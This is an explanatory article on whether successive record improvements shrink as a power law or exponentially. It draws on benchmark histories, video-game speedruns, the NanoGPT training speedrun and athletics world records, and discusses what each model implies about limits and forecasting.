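# Do successive benchmark improvements shrink as a power law or exponentially? Why short histories cannot tell

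## Two formulas for shrinking improvements, and what each implies

A machine learning benchmark is a fixed test with a fixed scoring rule, such as a set of photographs to classify or exam questions to answer. Researchers can use it to compare systems that different groups built in different years. A system that beats every earlier score sets a *record*, also called a state-of-the-art result. Early records tend to cut the error rate a lot, and later ones cut it by less.

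Two formulas could describe how improvements shrink. Under *power-law decay*, the typical size of the nth improvement is proportional to n raised to a negative power, so the ratio of the twentieth improvement to the tenth is typically the same as that of the tenth to the fifth. Under *exponential decay*, each improvement is typically the same fraction of the one before it. In *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, Erdil and Sevilla (2023) fitted both formulas to the records on 254 benchmarks. They were confident that improvements shrink, but could not establish which formula describes the shrinking. Exponential decay always implies an error rate that no future record will pass, whereas power-law decay implies one only if the improvements shrink fast enough.

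### Measuring an improvement

An invented benchmark has 1,000 questions. The first system to attempt it gets 30.6% of them wrong, and later systems have error rates of 26.3%, 23.6%, 25.0%, 21.6% and 20.0%, in that order. Counting the first result, five of these are records; the 25.0% is not, because an earlier system had reached 23.6%. The four reductions in error from each record to the next are the *improvements*. An improvement's position in the sequence is its *record number*, *t*, which here runs from 1 to 4. A benchmark's *history* is its full sequence of improvements.

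Percentage points are a poor unit for measuring the size of an improvement. A fall in error from 50% to 40% is ten points and a fall from 5% to 4% is one point, yet few researchers would call the second achievement ten times smaller, since both systems eliminated a fifth of the remaining mistakes. Measured in points, improvements on any benchmark must become tiny as the error nears zero, because few points are left, so the shrinkage would partly reflect the choice of unit.

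The proportional fall in error is a better unit at low error rates but misbehaves at high ones. A system that brings the error down from 99% to 98% has doubled the number of right answers, and the proportional fall records a change of about 1%. Log-odds treat both ends alike. For an error rate *p*, the log-odds are

$$\ln\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right),$$

the natural logarithm of the ratio of wrong answers to right ones. An error rate of 50% has log-odds of 0, one of 20% has −1.39, and one of 5% has −2.94. The size of an improvement is the drop in log-odds from one record to the next. On this scale the fall from 50% to 40% measures 0.405 and the fall from 5% to 4% measures 0.234. To match the larger step, a system starting at 5% would have to reach about 3.4%. The step from 99% to 98% measures 0.70, which gives the doubling of right answers its due.

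Erdil and Sevilla used log-odds because error rates lie between 0 and 1, and they tried no other scale, to avoid tuning their method to the data. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) provides some independent support for log-odds. It puts 179 AI models and 38 benchmarks on a common scale, with a model's score described as an S-shaped function of its capability minus the benchmark's difficulty. If that equation holds, the log-odds of the score rise linearly with capability, so equal steps in log-odds on one benchmark represent equal steps in capability. Ho, Denain and colleagues chose the S-shape largely for its simplicity, so their work suggests that log-odds are sensible but doesn't prove that they are correct.

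*Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) compares records across 3,765 benchmarks with very different metrics by dividing each step by the distance between the benchmark's first record and its latest. This scaling works well for mapping progress, but it would be useless for the present question because the steps in every history add to exactly 1, whether or not the benchmark has a limit.

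### The two equations

Write $s_t$ for the size of improvement number *t* in log-odds. The power-law specification is

$$\ln s_t = a + b \ln t + \varepsilon_t,$$

and the exponential specification is

$$\ln s_t = a + b\,t + \varepsilon_t.$$

The equations differ only in whether they use *t* or its logarithm. The coefficient *a* sets the general size of the improvements, and *b* sets how quickly they shrink. In both equations *b* is negative, but its values can't be compared between them. The last term, $\varepsilon_t$, is noise, which can make an actual improvement larger or smaller than the rule alone would give. Erdil and Sevilla assumed that this noise was normally distributed around zero.

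Without the logarithms and noise, the power law becomes $s_t = e^a t^b$, so doubling the record number always multiplies the improvement by $2^b$. The exponential becomes $s_t = e^a k^t$ with $k = e^b$, so adding one to the record number always multiplies the improvement by $k$.

Plotting the logarithm of the improvement against the logarithm of the record number gives a straight line for a power law. Plotting it against the record number itself gives a straight line for an exponential. An exponential history on the first plot falls gently at first and then ever more steeply, while a power-law history on the second falls steeply at first and then flattens out. An analyst with a long, clean history could in principle draw both plots and see which one is straight.

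Suppose the invented benchmark follows the power law with *a* = −1.545 and *b* = −0.573. These are the average coefficients that Erdil and Sevilla estimated for real benchmarks with a random effects model, a regression on many histories at once that assumes each history's coefficients come from a shared distribution. The first four improvements are then 0.213, 0.143, 0.114 and 0.096. Applied to a starting error of 30.6%, they produce the five records above, up to rounding.

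Exponential decay can also fit the same four numbers. The best-fitting line through their logarithms gives improvements of 0.200, 0.154, 0.119 and 0.091, each 0.77 times the one before. Each is within about 7% of its power-law counterpart. In error rates, the two sequences never differ by more than about a quarter of a percentage point, which on this benchmark is two or three questions out of 1,000.

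The rules nevertheless shrink the improvements in different ways. Under the exponential, each improvement is 23% smaller than the one before. Under the power law, the second improvement is 33% smaller than the first, the fourth is 15% smaller than the third, and the twentieth is only 3% smaller than the nineteenth. The two can match closely over the first four improvements because the power law's rate of shrinking starts above the exponential's and falls below it within that stretch.

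### Whether the improvements add up to a limit

A benchmark's eventual error rate depends on the sum of all the improvements still to come. If that sum is finite, the log-odds can fall only so far, and the error rate has a *floor*, a value above zero that records approach but never pass. Researchers often call this floor the irreducible loss. If the sum grows without bound, the log-odds fall without bound too, and the error rate approaches zero.

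The exponential case is a geometric sum. After an improvement of size *s*, the remaining ones are $sk$, $sk^2$, $sk^3$ and so on, and their total is

$$\frac{s\,k}{1-k}.$$

This sum is finite for any *k* below 1. With *k* = 0.77, all future improvements on the benchmark add up to about 3.3 times the latest one. An analyst who assumes exponential decay has therefore assumed a floor before looking at any scores, and uses the data only to locate it.

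For the power law, the sum of $t^b$ from 1 to some large number *T* stays within one unit of the corresponding integral,

$$\int_1^T t^b\,dt = \frac{T^{\,b+1}-1}{b+1} \quad (b \neq -1).$$

A floor exists only if *b* is below −1. In that case $T^{b+1}$ approaches zero as *T* grows, and the integral approaches $-1/(b+1)$. If *b* is above −1, $T^{b+1}$ grows without bound, and so does the integral. At exactly −1 the integral equals ln *T*, which also grows without bound, though very slowly. Erdil and Sevilla derived this condition for completion times in video-game speedrunning, where the sum is of improvements in the logarithm of the time. The same argument applies to log-odds.

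Improvements that follow a power law can therefore still have a limited total. If *b* were −1.5 on the invented benchmark and the first improvement were still 0.213, all improvements, continued forever, would add up to about 0.56, and the error rate would never fall below 20.2%. With *b* at −0.573, the improvements shrink too slowly for their total to have a limit. Improvements 5 to 8 together contribute 0.30, and improvements 9 to 16 contribute 0.41. Each improvement is smaller than the last, but each time the record number doubles, the next group has twice as many improvements, which more than makes up for their smaller size. Under the exponential, the same two groups contribute 0.20 and 0.09.

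The table below, which is a calculation from the two formulas and contains no observed data, continues both sequences past the fourth improvement.

| Record number | Improvement, power law | Improvement, exponential | Error afterwards, power law | Error afterwards, exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.213 | 0.200 | 26.3% | 26.5% |
| 2 | 0.143 | 0.154 | 23.6% | 23.6% |
| 3 | 0.114 | 0.119 | 21.6% | 21.5% |
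| 4 | 0.096 | 0.091 | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| 5 | 0.085 | 0.070 | 18.7% | 18.9% |
| 10 | 0.057 | 0.019 | 14.2% | 16.4% |
| 20 | 0.038 | 0.001 | 9.5% | 15.6% |
| 100 | 0.015 | under 0.001 | 1.8% | 15.6% |

The two formulas give nearly the same fifth improvement. By the tenth, the power law's improvement is three times as large as the exponential's, and by the twentieth it is about 28 times as large. The error rates take longer to diverge because they reflect all the improvements so far, and the early ones are the same under both formulas. Starting from 20% after the fourth improvement, the error under the power law falls to about 9.5% after the twentieth and continues to fall, while under the exponential it has nearly reached its floor of about 15.6%.

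Under the power law, bringing the error down to 0.1% takes roughly 400 improvements, but no benchmark in Erdil and Sevilla's data had more than 13. The formula's prediction that the error has no floor therefore concerns far more improvements than they observed on any benchmark.

All these figures are median improvements, calculated with the noise term set to zero, so under either equation an actual improvement is as likely to be larger as smaller. Erdil and Sevilla put the noise's standard deviation at around 1 on the logarithmic scale, which means that about one improvement in three is either more than 2.7 times the median or less than 1/2.7 of it. Unusually large improvements add more than equally rare small ones subtract, so the average improvement is about 1.65 times the median, and a real benchmark that followed either rule would probably get further than the table suggests. Noise of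 this kind changes where an exponential's floor is, but the exponential still has a floor, and a power law with *b* above −1 still has none.

### What the choice means for a forecast

Both equations predict how large the next improvement will be, if there is one, but not when it will come. Erdil and Sevilla treated size and timing as separate forecasting problems and said much less about timing. The separation matters because the pace of records can change a great deal. Epoch AI, the research organisation where Erdil and Sevilla worked, maintains an index that combines many benchmarks into one measure of language-model capability. OpenAI's GPT-4 led that index for 352 days from March 2023, while the 17 models that led after it, through June 2026, did so for a median of about seven weeks. If the invented benchmark received a record every 352 days, the sixteen improvements from the fifth to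 the twentieth would take more than 15 years. With a record every seven weeks, they would take a little over two years, and the power law would predict the same 9.5% error at the end.

Improvements can thus shrink while progress per year stays steady or even speeds up, provided that records arrive more often. Ott and colleagues point out that when a benchmark's best score stays flat for years, the cause may be a lack of technical progress, a lack of interest in the benchmark, or a ceiling that systems have already reached. Only the last is a floor in the sense used here. Neither formula describes a history that stops because researchers abandoned the benchmark.

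A formula for the size of improvements can help forecasters even if it leaves out when those improvements will happen. Epoch AI's *Power Laws in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, a summary of the study, describes the aim as anticipating what AI systems will be able to do and judging how plausible sudden jumps are. Forecasters also want to know whether a benchmark is close to saturation, the point at which little improvement is left to make. The answer depends heavily on the formula, since the same few records can suggest that a benchmark is nearly saturated or that most of its progress is still ahead.

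Something similar happens when analysts fit curves to scores over time, which mixes the size of improvements with their timing. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) did this for the best scores on five benchmarks, with seven to ten points for each. It compared two S-shaped curves, which level off, with a straight line, which does not, using a criterion that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters (lower is better). For MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, the criterion was 25.9 for the S-curve and 27.0 for the line, and the S-curve levelled off at 94% correct. For GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it was 43.5 for the line and 44.3 for the S-curve, which implies no limit below 100%. Such small differences are weak evidence that scores level off on one benchmark but not on the other. On HumanEval, a programming test, the best-fitting curve levelled off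 at 104%, above the maximum possible score.

The same difficulty arises in a dispute about the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. The evaluation organisation METR had found that this length grew exponentially. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, used 15 record-setting models released up to November 2025 to fit a curve that eventually flattens. They argued, without claiming to have refuted METR, that the data alone could not rule out either continued growth or a plateau, and that a forecaster who chooses between them is relying on some theory of where progress comes from.

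A forecaster may expect a floor for reasons unrelated to the shape of the history, such as mistakes in the test set. If the answer key is wrong for 2% of the questions, a system that answers every question correctly will still show an error rate of 2%. Ott and colleagues and Ho and colleagues both mention such defects as a reason scores may stop short of 100%. On such a benchmark, a power law with *b* above −1 cannot hold indefinitely, however well it describes the records so far. But the 2% comes from inspecting the questions, so it is not evidence for the exponential's floor of 15.6% in the example, which comes entirely from extending a line through four points.

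Whether a limit matters also depends on what the user values. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, observe that many bounded measures have close relatives that are unbounded. Accuracy stops at 100%, but the logarithm of 1 divided by the error rate, which roughly counts the nines in a figure such as 99.9%, can rise forever. Log-odds behave in nearly the same way once errors are rare. On the invented benchmark, the power law's eighty improvements from the twentieth to the hundredth raise accuracy from 90.5% to 98.2%. They would add little for a user who needs a system to be right nine times in ten, but a user who runs long chains of steps, any of which can spoil the result, would notice a fivefold reduction in mistakes. The choice of formula matters a great deal to that second user, and to anyone waiting for the error rate to drop below 10%, which happens at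 the nineteenth improvement under the power law and never under the exponential.

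## The case for a power law

The main evidence for a power law comes from video games. No benchmark in Erdil and Sevilla's data had more than 13 improvements, too few to show clearly how the improvements shrink. The researchers therefore studied video games, which have far longer histories of improvement, and then asked whether the same pattern held in machine learning.

### Why video games

Speedrunners compete to finish a computer game as fast as possible. A game can have several *categories*, each with its own rules and sequence of records. Sevilla (2021), in *Analysis of World Records in Speedrunning*, collected 1,462 runs from 22 categories of 15 games, hoping to learn about scientific discovery as well as games. Speedruns have two advantages over benchmarks. They are all measured in time, whereas benchmarks use many different metrics, and popular categories have dozens of records, which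 anyone can download from speedrun.com.

Sevilla first extrapolated record times against the calendar date, but his forecasts were no better than guessing that the record would not change. When he replaced the date with each record's position in its sequence, the fit improved a lot, and his forecasts of the last record in each category beat that guess. He suspected that a record's position tracks the total number of players' attempts more closely than the date does.

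### Fifty records on one line

For the joint study, Erdil and Sevilla took the 100 most popular games on the site and kept every category with at least 50 records as of October 2022. This gave them 25 categories and 1,731 records. A looser selection of 53 categories from the 1,000 most popular games gave much the same results.

They measured an improvement as the logarithm of the old record time divided by the new one. A cut from 300 seconds to 270 measures ln(300/270), or 0.105, and so does any other cut of 10%, whether the game takes five minutes or five hours. Their model is

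$$\ln \ln\left(\frac{R_t}{R_{t+1}}\right) = a + b \ln t + \varepsilon_t,$$

where $R_t$ is the record time before improvement number *t* and $R_{t+1}$ is the time after it. This is the same power-law equation as for benchmarks, with the logarithm of time in place of log-odds. Each category has its own *a* and *b*, drawn from normal distributions that all 25 share, so a category with few records can borrow information from the others.

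Before fitting the model, Erdil and Sevilla averaged the left-hand side over all categories at each record number and plotted the averages against the logarithm of the record number. The points fell close to a straight line. The spread between categories stayed about the same from early records to late ones, which supports the model's assumption that the noise has a constant size.

A straight line over 50 records is much stronger evidence than a straight line over five. In the model that Erdil and Sevilla fitted to the first 50 records, a typical first improvement cuts the time by 8%, the tenth by about 1% and the forty-ninth by 0.22%. An exponential can match any two of those figures, but not all three. An exponential that matches the first and tenth takes about three milliseconds off an hour-long run at the forty-ninth improvement, where the power law takes off eight seconds. One that matches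 the first and forty-ninth has a tenth improvement of about 4%, four times the power law's figure. These numbers are calculated from the fitted line, and an average over 25 categories need not have the same shape as any one of them. But Erdil and Sevilla also show a good straight-line fit for an individual *Zelda* category.

### Forecasting the later records

Erdil and Sevilla next tested whether the power law could forecast. They fitted the random effects model to the first 10 records in each category and used it to predict the size of all 1,481 later improvements. They compared it with three alternatives:

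- a forecast of no improvement, every time;
- a separate power law for each category, with nothing shared between categories;
- an exponential moving average, which predicts the next improvement from a weighted average of earlier ones and gives recent ones the most weight.

Despite its name, the moving average is unrelated to exponential decay in the size of improvements. Erdil and Sevilla chose its weights after the fact to give it the best possible score. The moving average and the separate power laws could also use every record before the one being forecast, while the random effects model used only the first 10.

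The main score was the mean L2 error, the square root of the average squared miss. It was 3.203% for the random effects model, 3.221% for the separate power laws, 3.319% for the moving average and 3.332% for predicting no improvement. The methods differ more on the plain average of the misses, which was 0.591%, 0.615%, 0.678% and 0.768% in the same order.

The L2 errors are close together because of a few enormous improvements. When the forecast is always no improvement, the error equals the improvement itself, so the 0.768% is also the average improvement. The L2 error for the same forecasts is more than four times as large. Six or seven improvements of 50% each would produce an L2 error that large, even if every other forecast were perfect. All the methods had trouble with the largest improvements, and squaring those errors makes them outweigh the differences between methods on the rest.

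The random effects model's advantage over the no-improvement forecast is nevertheless highly significant, with *p* below 10⁻⁵. Erdil and Sevilla repeatedly drew random samples from the 1,481 forecasts and recalculated the difference between the two methods' errors each time. The random effects model had the smaller error in almost every sample. Cases that are hard for one method are usually hard for the other, so much of the noise cancels in the difference.

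That result is less impressive than it sounds, because the test covers only occasions when someone set a new record. A forecast of zero is therefore always too low, and any positive forecast less than twice the true improvement is more accurate.

The model's advantage over the moving average is not statistically significant (*p* = 0.15), even though the moving average's L2 error is almost as high as that of the no-improvement forecast. This is probably because the moving average's errors vary from case to case. After one huge improvement it predicts another large one, which is usually wrong but occasionally helps a lot. The difference between the model's error and the moving average's therefore depends heavily on which cases are sampled.

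Erdil and Sevilla repeated the test with other cutoffs, fitting the random effects model to between 3 and 30 records per category. The table gives the mean L2 errors.

| Cutoff | Random effects model | Separate power laws | Moving average | No improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 records | 3.285% | 3.538% | 3.790% | 3.546% |
| 5 records | 3.163% | 3.173% | 3.447% | 3.314% |
| 10 records | 3.203% | 3.221% | 3.319% | 3.332% |
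| 20 records | 1.224% | 1.225% | 1.268% | 1.346% |
| 30 records | 1.272% | 1.252% | 1.281% | 1.357% |

Sharing information between categories helps most when each category has few records, and at a cutoff of 30 the separate power laws do slightly better than the random effects model. The moving average is worse than predicting no improvement at cutoffs of 3 and 5, but clearly better at 20 and 30. Erdil and Sevilla point out that a power law would produce this pattern. With an exponent of −0.934, the fourth improvement is typically 24% smaller than the third, so an average of past improvements is soon out of date. But the thirty-first is typically only 3% smaller than the thirtieth, so a forecaster can average over many past improvements with little loss of accuracy.

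None of these alternatives was the exponential formula, and Erdil and Sevilla report no direct comparison between it and the power law on speedruns. The test is still indirect evidence against exponential decay, because an exponential fitted to 10 records would soon predict almost no further improvement. Its errors on the later records would probably have been close to those in the table's last column.

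They also combined the power law with a simple model of the time between records to forecast the record eight weeks ahead. The mean L2 error was 3.17%, compared with 3.99% when assuming no change, a highly significant difference. Sevilla had left this problem open in 2021.

### An exponent close to −1

Over the first 50 records in each category, the average value of *b* is −0.934, with a 95% interval from −1.011 to −0.858. A power law has a floor only if *b* is below −1, and the interval includes values on both sides of −1, so Erdil and Sevilla could not say whether the typical speedrun has a floor. Individual categories vary around the average with a standard deviation of about 0.09. If they follow the normal distribution that the model assumes, roughly a quarter of them have a *b* below −1.

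Whether the records have a floor would make little difference to any record that players are likely to set. Suppose a category starts with a time of ten minutes and a first improvement of 8%. With *b* at −1.011, the floor is about a third of a second. With *b* at −0.934 there is no floor, but after a million records the time would still be nearly a minute and a half. The formula must fail at some point in either case, because it eventually predicts times too short for any player to achieve.

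Players' beliefs about floors can also be wrong. Gameplay's *Speedrun Science* reports that the speedrunner Kosmic finished *Super Mario Bros.* in 4 minutes 55.913 seconds in September 2018. For the next two years, people considered a time under 4:55 impossible. In April 2021 another player, Niftski, finished in 4:54.948.

A fit to fewer of the same records gives a different and more definite answer. When Erdil and Sevilla fitted the model to only the first 10 records in each category, the average *b* was −1.297, with an interval from −1.514 to −1.081. Because the whole interval is below −1, an analyst with only those records would have concluded that speedruns have a floor, at about 59% of the first record time. The fit to 50 records passes that supposed floor at around the 125th record. The model fitted to 10 records forecast later improvements better than the alternatives did, but it gave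 a poor estimate of where the improvements would end.

### Are benchmarks far from their floors?

Erdil and Sevilla concluded from the power law that machine learning benchmarks were far from saturation. The average exponent for benchmarks, −0.573, implies no floor on error rates, but Erdil and Sevilla suspected that most benchmarks do have one, and expected improvements to shrink faster as systems approached it. Since the data showed no sign of such a slowdown, they inferred that the floors were still some way off.

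This argument depends on the power law being right, because an exponential fitted to shrinking improvements always implies a floor, often close to the latest record. Epoch AI's summary of the study qualifies the conclusion with "Assuming a power-law decay". Erdil and Sevilla's own benchmark forecasts favoured the power law only slightly.

The short speedrun histories are another reason for caution, although they don't clearly count against the conclusion. Improvements appeared to shrink faster in the early speedrun records than they did in the long run. If short benchmark histories are biased in the same direction, benchmarks had even more room left than Erdil and Sevilla thought. But benchmarks may behave differently from speedruns, in which case the comparison doesn't help.

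Later events partly support the conclusion. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined 60 text-based language-model benchmarks and found that nearly half were saturated, with higher rates among older benchmarks. They call a benchmark saturated when its scores no longer reliably distinguish the best models and those models score close to the highest the benchmark appears to allow. They give the programming test HumanEval as one example of quick saturation.

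This does not refute the study, because a benchmark can saturate only after systems have used up the room for improvement. Erdil and Sevilla's records ended in November 2021, and we would expect large gains after that date if the floors had been distant. The gains do rule out reading "far from saturation" as "many years from saturation", but the study never made the second claim.

The two studies are also only loosely comparable. Akhtar and colleagues chose benchmarks that developers of language models use, while Erdil and Sevilla collected benchmarks of many kinds from Papers with Code, a public database of results. Akhtar and colleagues also use the best score so far in place of the true ceiling, because they rarely have a reliable estimate of it. Their index measures how tightly the top five scores cluster compared with the expected measurement error, so it can be high when the leading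 models are all stuck at a poor score, a condition they call stagnation. Later models may improve on those scores, as some have after a change of method, so a high index does not show that a benchmark has reached its ceiling.

### How often to expect a jump

Erdil and Sevilla also conclude that sudden large improvements are rare but possible. About one improvement in fifty should be ten times the recent size. This follows from the large amount of noise in the model, which implies that about 95% of improvements should fall within a range whose upper end is about 54 times its lower end.

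They illustrate this with a benchmark whose first improvement is 1 in log-odds, which would cut an error rate of 50% to 27%. By about the fifty-fifth improvement, the median would be only 0.135, which would cut 50% to 47%, but the next improvement would still have about a 2% chance of being as large as the first. As a check, they counted how often the model's forecasts were wrong by a factor of 7.4 or more. This should happen about 2% of the time, and they found roughly that rate.

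The one-in-fifty figure is approximate and depends on what "recent size" means. Given the estimated noise, one improvement in sixty will be at least ten times the median that the model predicts. But someone watching a benchmark compares each improvement with the previous one, which may itself have been unusually small. If the noise in successive improvements is independent, about one improvement in fifteen to twenty will be at least ten times the one before it. Such a jump is therefore weaker evidence that the pace of progress has changed than it might appear.

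This conclusion depends less on the power law than the one about saturation does, because the exponential formula also has a noise term. If the noise were the same size in both formulas, improvements ten times the median would be about equally common, but their effect on the error rate would differ. On the invented benchmark from the previous section, a twentieth improvement of that size would lower the error rate from about 9.8% to 6.9% under the power law. Under the exponential, it would lower an error rate of 15.6% by only about 0.2 percentage points.

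### Are speedruns a fair guide to machine learning?

When Sevilla published his first analysis, one reader objected that we can learn little about technology from speedruns, because in many of the games the best time was less than three times as fast as the first, while technologies have improved by several orders of magnitude. Another pointed out that human dexterity limits speedruns, since players know of techniques too precise for anyone to perform.

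*On the Records* (Berdahl, Bhat and colleagues, 2017) provides some support for these doubts. It compares 171 sequences of records from sports, games, biology and technology. The average improvement per record was smallest in sports, larger in games and largest in technology, which was also the only field where records tended to accelerate. Because record histories differ systematically between fields, a pattern found in games needs separate confirmation elsewhere. The study did not test whether improvements shrink as a power law, so it doesn't show that the formula fails for technology.

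The NanoGPT speedrun combines the two activities. Contributors try to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight graphics processors. METR (2026) counted 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026, which brought the time down from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. This is a 31-fold gain, so the objection that a speedrun can improve only by a factor of three or so does not apply here. The history is also far longer than that of any benchmark in Erdil and Sevilla's data, although it tracks training time rather than error rate.

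*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) lists the first ten record times, which end at 7.8 minutes. Both formulas can pass through 45 minutes at the first record, 7.8 at the tenth and 1.43 at the seventy-seventh. The power law then has an exponent of about −0.89, close to the average for video games, while under the exponential each improvement is 0.92 times the one before. The table compares the two formulas at points not used to fit them. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* gives the time of about 3 minutes in January 2025, around the twentieth record. The late improvements come from *Aster* (2026), which reports gains by participating AI systems.

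| | Observed | Power law | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time at about the 20th record | about 3 minutes | 4.5 minutes | 3.1 minutes |
| Improvement at the 60th record | 0.9% | 1.5% | 0.3% |
| Improvement at the 69th record | 1.6% | 1.3% | 0.1% |

The exponential is much closer at the twentieth record and the power law is closer at the other two, but neither fits the whole history well. The calculation is rough and uses a single noisy history, and the two late improvements are not a random sample. Still, it suggests that sizeable improvements can continue for longer in machine learning than a simple exponential predicts.

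An analyst could easily have mistaken a pause in the same competition for a floor. The record stayed near 3 minutes from January to July 2025, after contributors had applied a long list of optimisations, and then fell by about 20% in three months. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach expects the competition to reach a limit eventually, as he thinks tightly constrained tasks do. The timed run includes fixed steps such as loading data, which take a growing share of the time as training gets faster. But he thinks training efficiency could improve by several more orders of magnitude first, especially if the rules allowed larger changes to the model's design. METR adds that a list of records contains only the ideas that worked, and that lessons from such a small model may not apply to the largest ones.

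A good explanation of why speedruns follow a power law would make it easier to judge whether benchmarks should too. Erdil and Sevilla considered the simplest candidate, in which each attempt is a random draw from a fixed distribution and sets a record if it beats all earlier draws. A record in the top 10% of the distribution takes ten attempts to beat on average. The new record will be around the top 5%, so the next takes twenty. Waiting times should grow exponentially, by a factor of about 2.7 per record in the long run. In both speedruns and benchmarks, they are actually roughly constant or grow slowly. Berdahl and colleagues likewise found that independent draws from a fixed distribution matched almost none of their histories.

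The model can produce steady gaps if the number of attempts grows exponentially. A power law with *b* = −1, which is close to the speedrun estimate, then corresponds to one particular distribution of attempts. Erdil and Sevilla found this fix unconvincing because someone free to choose both the distribution and the rate of attempts can reproduce any history.

They also warned that the power law in speedruns might come from an early surplus of effort relative to a game's difficulty, which they call a resource overhang. They did not know whether benchmarks have a similar surplus. Without one, they said, improvements in machine learning might not shrink in the same way.

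## The case for exponential decay towards a limit

The case for exponential decay starts from the fact that the speedrunning power law, extrapolated far enough, predicts times no player could achieve. Many tasks have a limit, and people have less left to gain as they approach it. If each advance closes about the same share of the remaining gap, improvements shrink exponentially.

Suppose a benchmark has a floor at an error rate of 10%, and the first system gets 30% of the questions wrong. The gap is 20 points. If each record closes a quarter of the gap, the error rate falls to 25%, then 21.25%, then about 18.4%. The improvements are 5, 3.75 and 2.8 points, each three quarters of the one before. In general, let $g_t$ be the gap just before improvement number *t*, and *q* the share that each improvement closes. Then

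$$s_t = q\,g_t, \qquad g_{t+1} = (1-q)\,g_t,$$

$$s_{t+1} = q\,g_{t+1} = (1-q)\,s_t.$$

The second line is exponential decay with *k* = 1 − *q*.

An advance could plausibly remove a constant share of the remaining mistakes if it works on all of them at once. A better training method, for example, might correct a quarter of them whether 200 remain or 20. Random search can also close a constant share of the remaining gap on average, if the distribution of attempts has a hard edge.

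The argument needs both assumptions, and the existence of a limit is much easier to defend. A power law with *b* below −1 also has a limit, but each improvement closes a smaller share of the remaining gap than the one before. With *b* at −1.5, the first improvement closes 38% of the distance to the limit, and the tenth closes about 5% of what remains. Evidence that a task has a limit is therefore not by itself evidence for exponential decay.

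### A century of world records

The most developed version of the argument comes from athletics, where researchers have fitted curves with limits to world records for decades. Deakin (1967) described the usual procedure in a study of the mile, which then had 19 recognised records. The analyst picks a type of curve that levels off, fits it to the records and reads off the limit.

In *The Citius End*, Berthelot, Thibault and colleagues (2008) applied an exponential version of this procedure to 3,263 world records from all 147 measurable Olympic events in five disciplines, from 1896 to 2007. A single curve could not describe a typical event, so they split each event's history into periods. Their algorithm started with three records, added later ones one at a time, and began a new period where the quality of the fit peaked. Within each period, the record approaches a limit exponentially, and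 the limit and rate differ between periods.

The procedure produced 363 periods, about two and a half per event, with an average of nine records in each. On average, the curves explained 91% of the variation within a period. In 1896 the records stood at about 75% of their estimated limits, and by 2007 they had reached 99%. For 125 events, Berthelot and colleagues predicted when the record would come within 0.05% of its limit, which is about 0.005 seconds in the 100 metres. They expected half of the events to reach that point by 2027 and 90% by 2068.

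The same research group found a similar pattern outside the Olympics. In *From Oxford to Hawaii*, Desgorces, Berthelot and colleagues (2008) fitted the piecewise exponential to ten old outdoor contests, including the Oxford–Cambridge boat race and swims across the English Channel. The fit explained 95% of the variation. *Has Athletic Performance Reached its Peak?* adds that non-linear models all predict that performance will not improve indefinitely. This is weaker evidence of a limit than it appears, because the exponential and S-shaped curves used in those models level off by design.

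The close fits are also weaker evidence than their percentages suggest. World records move in only one direction, so almost any smooth curve will follow nine of them closely, especially when an algorithm can start a new curve wherever the old one stops fitting. Berthelot and colleagues compared their curves with a straight line, which eventually predicts a 100-metre time of zero. Fitting better than a straight line shows that progress slows down, which is also true under a power law.

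These results are also hard to apply here because Berthelot and colleagues fitted records against calendar time, whereas the two formulas in this debate describe improvements by record number. The patterns by time and by record number match only if records arrive at a steady pace. Suppose the gap to the limit halves every six years. A record every two years then closes about 21% of the remaining gap each time, but a record every six years closes 50%. If records become rarer while the curve in calendar time stays exponential, each record must close a larger share of the remaining gap than the one before.

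From 1971, the number of new Olympic records per event per year fell from 0.72 to 0.17. The average size of an improvement fell by less, from 2.4% in the first 30 years of the data to 1.0% in the last ten. Much of the flattening in the curves since 1971 therefore probably comes from longer waits between records, which neither formula describes.

### How the predicted limits have fared

Afrik-News (2008) reported the French team's forecast limit for the men's 100 metres as 9.67 seconds, when the record stood at 9.74. Usain Bolt beat that limit the following year, running 9.58.

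Bolt beat the predicted limit by 0.9%. That is a small error for a curve fitted to a century of records, but the curve was meant to estimate how much improvement remained, and its estimate was only 0.7%. Berthelot and colleagues gave their limits an average uncertainty of ±2.28%. For the 100 metres, that gives a range of about 9.45 to 9.89 seconds, so the true limit could have been 3% below the existing record, or the record could already have passed it. The study's headline result has the same problem. If records stand on average at 99% of their limits and the limits are uncertain by more than 2%, the uncertainty is larger than the remaining gap.

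Distance running since then gives mixed evidence. *Breaking the Mile Barrier* (Grivas, 2026) reports that the men's mile record stood for 27 years until Josh Kerr ran 3:42.66 in 2026, a provisional record that cut the old time by only 0.21%. That is roughly the size of improvement we would expect near a limit. The marathon fits that pattern less well. The men's record fell by 78 seconds in 2018, 30 in 2022 and 34 in 2023, with help from new shoe technology (NBC Sports, 2026). In April 2026 Sabastian Sawe ran 1:59:30, which KBC's *Sabastian Sawe’s sub-two-hour marathon ratified by World Athletics* (2026) describes as the first legal marathon under two hours. He cut the record by 65 seconds, about twice as much as either of the two previous improvements.

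These three events can't settle a prediction about half of 125, and the prediction isn't due until 2027. It also assumes that present conditions continue. That is fair, since new shoes change the task, but it makes the limit hard to test, because a defender can always say that conditions changed if a record passes it. Emig and Adam (2024), in *Evolution of world running record performances for men and women*, found this pattern in running, where two decades of stagnation were followed by new records that they think technology probably assisted.

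The team claimed more in public than in its paper. CORDIS's *Sporting world records to end in 2060* reports the team's claim that nobody would set a new world record after that year, but the paper expected a tenth of the events to still be outside the 0.05% margin in 2068.

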